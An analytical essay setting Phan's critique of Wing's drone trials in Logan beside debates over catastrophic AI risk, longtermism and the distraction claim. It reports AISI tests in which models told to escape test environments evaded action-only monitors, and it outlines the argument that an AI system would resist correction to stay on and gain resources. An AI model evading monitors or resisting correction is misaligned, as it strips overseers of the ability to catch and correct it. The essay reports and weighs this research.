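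*Testbed Australia* (Phan, 2024) lists the convict prison at Port Arthur, medical experiments on Aboriginal people in the central deserts and nuclear tests at Maralinga alongside recent trials by Spotify, Tinder and Facebook. Not all of the historical cases fit the claim about whiteness. Britain tested nuclear weapons at Maralinga because the land was remote and officials gave little weight to the Aboriginal people who lived there, not because those people resembled the British.

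A company may test a product on people because they resemble its future customers, or because it would face few consequences for harming them. Phan's remark that Australia has long served as a "low risk" site for high-risk procedures fits the second reason better. Choosing Logan for a representative sample of customers would have been ordinary market research, but residents have a much more serious grievance if Wing chose it because it expected poor people to complain less.

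In the film, one resident guesses that Wing came to Logan to sell cheap items in a poor area, and another points to how large and multicultural it is. Neither had inside knowledge, and the interviewer had just told one of them that Logan "has a bit of a reputation". Their answers show what some residents believe about how a big company sees them, but they are poor evidence of why Wing came.

### Why Wing chose Australia

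Wing's statements suggest more mundane reasons. In *Testing in the Australian skies*, Burgess (2017), its chief executive at the time, wrote that the company's earlier deliveries in Virginia had gone to an open field. Near Canberra it could practise delivering to people's yards, each with its own trees, sheds and power lines. There was also demand, because residents had to drive 40 minutes there and back for a carton of milk.

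Regulation probably helped draw Wing to Australia too. In its response to the government, Wing praised "outcomes-based" regulation, in which the authorities set a safety goal and the company decides how to meet it, and said that Australian policies had helped it to grow. Low fees were not part of the attraction. Wing complained that Australia was one of the most expensive countries in which to fly commercial drones, with registration costing $45 per drone, compared with $5 in the United States.

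None of these statements mentions ethnic diversity as a reason, but that is weak evidence that it played no part. Wing was writing for the public and for regulators whose goodwill it needed, and a company that had picked a suburb for its poverty would be unlikely to say so. The statements also explain the choice of Australia or the Canberra region better than the choice of Logan.

Wing has also operated in Canberra, one of Australia's richest cities, so it doesn't always choose poor areas. It ran an early trial in Finland, which was never a British settler colony. A place therefore doesn't need a history of colonial testing to attract Wing, though that history could still have made Australia more attractive.

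I would look for that effect in the regulation.

Australian officials may welcome trials partly because they are used to thinking of the country as a good place for them. Phan's project is compatible with this idea, since ADM+S's *Testbed Australia* asks how landscape, policy and official language help make the country suitable for testing. To support the idea, a historian would have to find officials or executives who drew on the older experiments, or the thinking behind them, when they approved the drones. In *Uneven development*, a reply to another scholar's article on data and colonialism, Halpern asks for this kind of specific evidence and cautions against broad analogies between past empires and today's platforms.

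The claim about diversity needs a different test, such as comparing Logan with Australian suburbs that have similar yards, population density and airspace but fewer migrants. If Wing considered several of these suburbs and chose Logan for its mix of people, the company's planning documents should show that.

In a published response to Phan's article, the media scholar Julia Velkova accepts the argument and proposes two extensions, but raises neither of these problems. She first proposes connecting drone experiments with global logistics and militarism, and studying how technologies move between commercial and military targets once an experiment ends. This would require further evidence, such as contracts or software that passed from grocery deliveries to an army. She also asks whether scholars could use testbeds for their own experiments. For example, in the next suburb on Wing's list, they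 could measure the noise and survey a random sample of households before the first drone arrives, then do both again a year later.

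## How this criticism differs from arguments about catastrophic AI risk

Phan does not seem to have published a view on whether AI could wipe out humanity, or to have written about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, or longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Neither ANU Reporter's profile of her nor the Australian Academy of the Humanities' summary of her Hancock Lecture mentions these topics. She may have discussed them in the lecture itself or in recent talks, so the lack of published writing is poor evidence that she thinks the risk of extinction is small.

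In October 2025, Phan's former research centre, ADM+S, republished *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), in which three of five experts answered no. Phan was not one of the five and had left the centre the year before, so the majority answer is not evidence of her own view.

Phan comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk when she tells ANU Reporter that she doesn't think there is "anything inevitable about where we are" with AI. She added that people wrongly treat technology as something they can't undo because it already exists. Her remark counts against the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive whatever people do. It doesn't show what she thinks about extinction, because activists who campaign for governments to halt the most advanced AI also deny that it is inevitable.

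Phan criticises descriptions that leave out people's history and position, so she would probably ask whom the word "humanity" stands for. She has also studied who pays for AI ethics, so she would probably ask who pays for AI safety. Neither question implies a view on how likely a catastrophe is. Her allies, rather than Phan herself, have made arguments of this kind about extinction.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

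Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to such harm. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

One route to catastrophe is misuse. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system built to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The other route is loss of control. People can't specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal that differs from theirs. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains resources, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it also plans and persuades much better than people do, people may not be able to take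 back control.

People who put this risk first don't need to think it likely. They point out that a company can retrain faulty speech software and a court can compensate a rejected tenant, but nobody can fix a mistake after extinction, which would also kill everyone alive. Swoboda and colleagues write that humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

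They also argue that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, and recent measurements support this. Companies increasingly use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and often assign a second model to monitor them. The monitor reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracked the properties that make such monitoring work and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. According to the institute's accompanying article, "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When testers told models to break out of weakly secured test environments, the newer models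 also more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. Earlier that year, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might get worse.

The testers told the models to escape, so that result concerns whether a monitor would catch an attempt, and gives little evidence about whether a model would try unprompted. It supports one step of the argument, that people might not notice a misbehaving system in time. The other steps, that a system would acquire a dangerous goal and be capable enough to achieve it, need their own evidence. But these are measurements of existing systems, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole case as science fiction.

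### Why the case does not need longtermism

Critics often treat concern about extinction and longtermism as one view. A little arithmetic separates them. About 8 billion people are alive. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all of them, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

This calculation counts only people alive today. Even someone who cares only about them, and who thinks the risk is about 1%, therefore has reason to treat it as one of the most important in the world, provided that some policy could reduce it.

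Longtermism makes the biggest difference when the probability of human extinction is tiny. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 8,000, fewer than die from many ordinary causes each year. A longtermist might also count 100 trillion people who would otherwise live in the future. That adds 100 million to the expected loss, so the risk still comes first.

Much of the criticism targets this second calculation. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, object that future generations are so numerous that they outweigh every present concern, however speculative the danger. That is a good objection to strong longtermism, but it doesn't address the figure of 80 million, which a critic has to answer by disputing the 1%.

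### Whom "humanity" includes

Müller and Spielkamp also criticise an "illusion of neutrality". They argue that a policy of preventing extinction favours whatever can be calculated, though it seems neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. The calculation can include trillions of lives but not dignity or justice, so people whose rights a system violates today are overlooked.

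Other critics make related points about universalism. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticizes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants AI to serve human interests, for assuming that those interests are universal and free of conflict. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy people in the global North rank extinction first among AI's risks. It mentions Kenya, where misinformation was doing political damage before large language models arrived.

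The obvious reply is that extinction is one of the few outcomes that would kill landlords and tenants alike, so the word "humanity" doesn't obscure who would be harmed. People can also agree that an AI system shouldn't kill them even if they disagree about justice, religion or the right level of rent.

This reply works for extinction, but not for lesser catastrophes or for policies meant to reduce the risk. An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in places with few hospitals. A law that let only three companies train the largest models might protect everyone from misuse, but it would also make those companies richer. The critics' question about who is harmed and who bears the burden therefore applies to most of what a government might do about catastrophic risk. Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making hypothetical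 superhuman systems the sole focus.

### Whether extinction talk is a distraction

In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to disagree with it. The editors' complaint is now the best-known argument against the catastrophic-risk camp. It combines a claim about what people worry about with one about where money and political effort go.

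Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics, which were AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms and its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across topics.

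Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If people can worry only so much, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on those ratings, with p-values adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

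| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only one of the six results, the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, suggests distraction. Its adjusted p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the drop did not recur in the larger third study. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If headlines had no effect, about three or four of the 69 tests would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

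In the third study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, whereas messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. The simple version of the distraction argument, that fear of extinction makes readers forget about bias, looks wrong.

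The experiments are limited even as a test of worry. Participants read five headlines once, while the critics are concerned with years of coverage. Participants can also rate every danger highly on a scale, but people dividing a budget cannot give every danger a large share.

### Money and policy attention

If a regulator moved six of its ten investigators from discrimination complaints to testing new models for dangerous capabilities, people who complain about discrimination would wait longer, even if every voter were as worried about discrimination as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between public worry and institutional resources, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post,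 misses this distinction when it cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The critics Müller and Spielkamp write that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, citing a 2023 overview. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix (2024), for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that organisations linked to longtermism and to effective altruism, a movement to do good as efficiently as possible, spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. According to Müller and Spielkamp, one such fellow joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

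This is decent evidence of influence, but showing distraction also requires evidence that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms. If Open Philanthropy's donors hadn't funded work on catastrophic risk, they might have bought malaria nets rather than paid for audits of housing ads. A better test would follow individual funders and agencies over time to see whether their spending on discrimination or privacy fell as their spending on catastrophic risk rose.

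Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence against such a shift in legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also doubt that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. But one governor's choices aren't conclusive, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction could occur. For example, cleaning a dataset of bias and toxicity might do nothing about a system that escapes control, so funders have to choose how much of each kind of work to support.

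### Where the idea came from

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google became a test case for corporate ethics, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a more ambitious argument about why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can do. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the goal grows out of a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. In their view, that movement's discriminatory attitudes persist among the people building AGI, who use the language of safety to avoid answering for harm to marginalised people.

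Torres, who belonged to this movement for ten years and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. In Torres's account, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic got their belief that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction from the movement. The field of AI safety also came from the movement. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Crary (2026) adds that longtermism gives the companies a moral excuse, because a glorious future can seem to outweigh the harm they do while pursuing it.

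The history helps explain why a few companies set out to build AGI and why their founders talked about extinction from the start, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary. Whether a monitor catches an agent that is trying to escape doesn't depend on who first worried about escape, and AISI's testers could have got the same result without having heard of transhumanism. The claim that extinction talk favours AI's builders is only partly true. Such talk can make a product sound powerful, but some of the people who most often talk about extinction want governments to stop the builders altogether.

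One part of Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on history. According to their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Institutes now test general-purpose models for particular abilities before release, which partly answers the objection, but they can't test every use. Someone worried about extinction could also accept the objection as another reason not to build AGI.

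Crary's doubts about the technology itself are less convincing now. She thinks it is unclear why language models should become "agentic", by which she means able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Taylor and colleagues describe models that already carry out long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. These models may lack agency in Crary's sense, but a system can do a lot of damage without that kind of agency.

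### Agreement about safety branding

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works mainly on catastrophic risk, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

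Torres signed it, as did Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, and Simone Browne, who studies race and surveillance. So did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, who all count extinction among their main concerns. Phan's name does not appear on the statement's website, but the site shows only a fraction of the signatories.

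The complaint about branding closely resembles what Phan and her co-editors wrote about ethics, that a company can acquire it as a commodity and use it for protection against criticism. The statement doesn't mention their work, so the comparison is an inference, but it suggests that people who fear extinction now distrust corporate safety for much the same reason that Phan's group distrusted corporate ethics. The agreement is narrow, because the signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, and people who reject the same company's claim to be safe can still want opposite things from a government.

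The camps also share the argument, made in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp describe one way this might happen, in which human rights violations erode democracy, and weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against a larger threat. Nobody has measured how strong these links are. If they are strong, some work on present harms also addresses catastrophic risk.

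### What still divides them

Despite that overlap, a government that can't pay for everything still has to choose which harms to address first. People who prioritise catastrophe argue that society can recover from biased advertising but not from extinction. Their critics can answer that present harms are certain, and that some are irreversible for the person who suffers them. Someone wrongly deported to a war zone, for example, may not live to receive compensation. Müller and Spielkamp also hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. Someone who accepts that will resist the calculation involving 80 million, even if the 1% is correct.

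The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can know that the 1% is correct. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome such as human extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. Müller and Spielkamp reply that such numbers are personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike the frequencies from tossing a coin. They are right, but nobody can collect frequencies for an event that can happen only once. *Big bang, low bar* treats the question as one of ordinary risk assessment, in which a worse possible outcome deserves attention at a lower probability. The AISI tests partly address this problem, because they replace a guess about the distant future with a measurement that anyone can repeat on next year's models. Phan's methods, such as interviews and the study of documents, are better suited to finding out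 what a technology has already done to people, and they can't supply a probability of extinction.

The disagreement about who decides may be the hardest to resolve. Work on catastrophic risk gives specialists a large role because few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and publishing the details could be dangerous. Phan regards rule by technical experts as a threat to marginalised people, so she would probably object to leaving these decisions to them, though this is again an inference. Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing "something undesirable", and people who aren't specialists can have a view on what is undesirable. A parliament could decide that, along with how much risk is acceptable, while specialists ran the tests. Müller and Spielkamp want citizens to have a say earlier, on which systems companies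 should build at all. Some people concerned about catastrophic risk want that choice too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.
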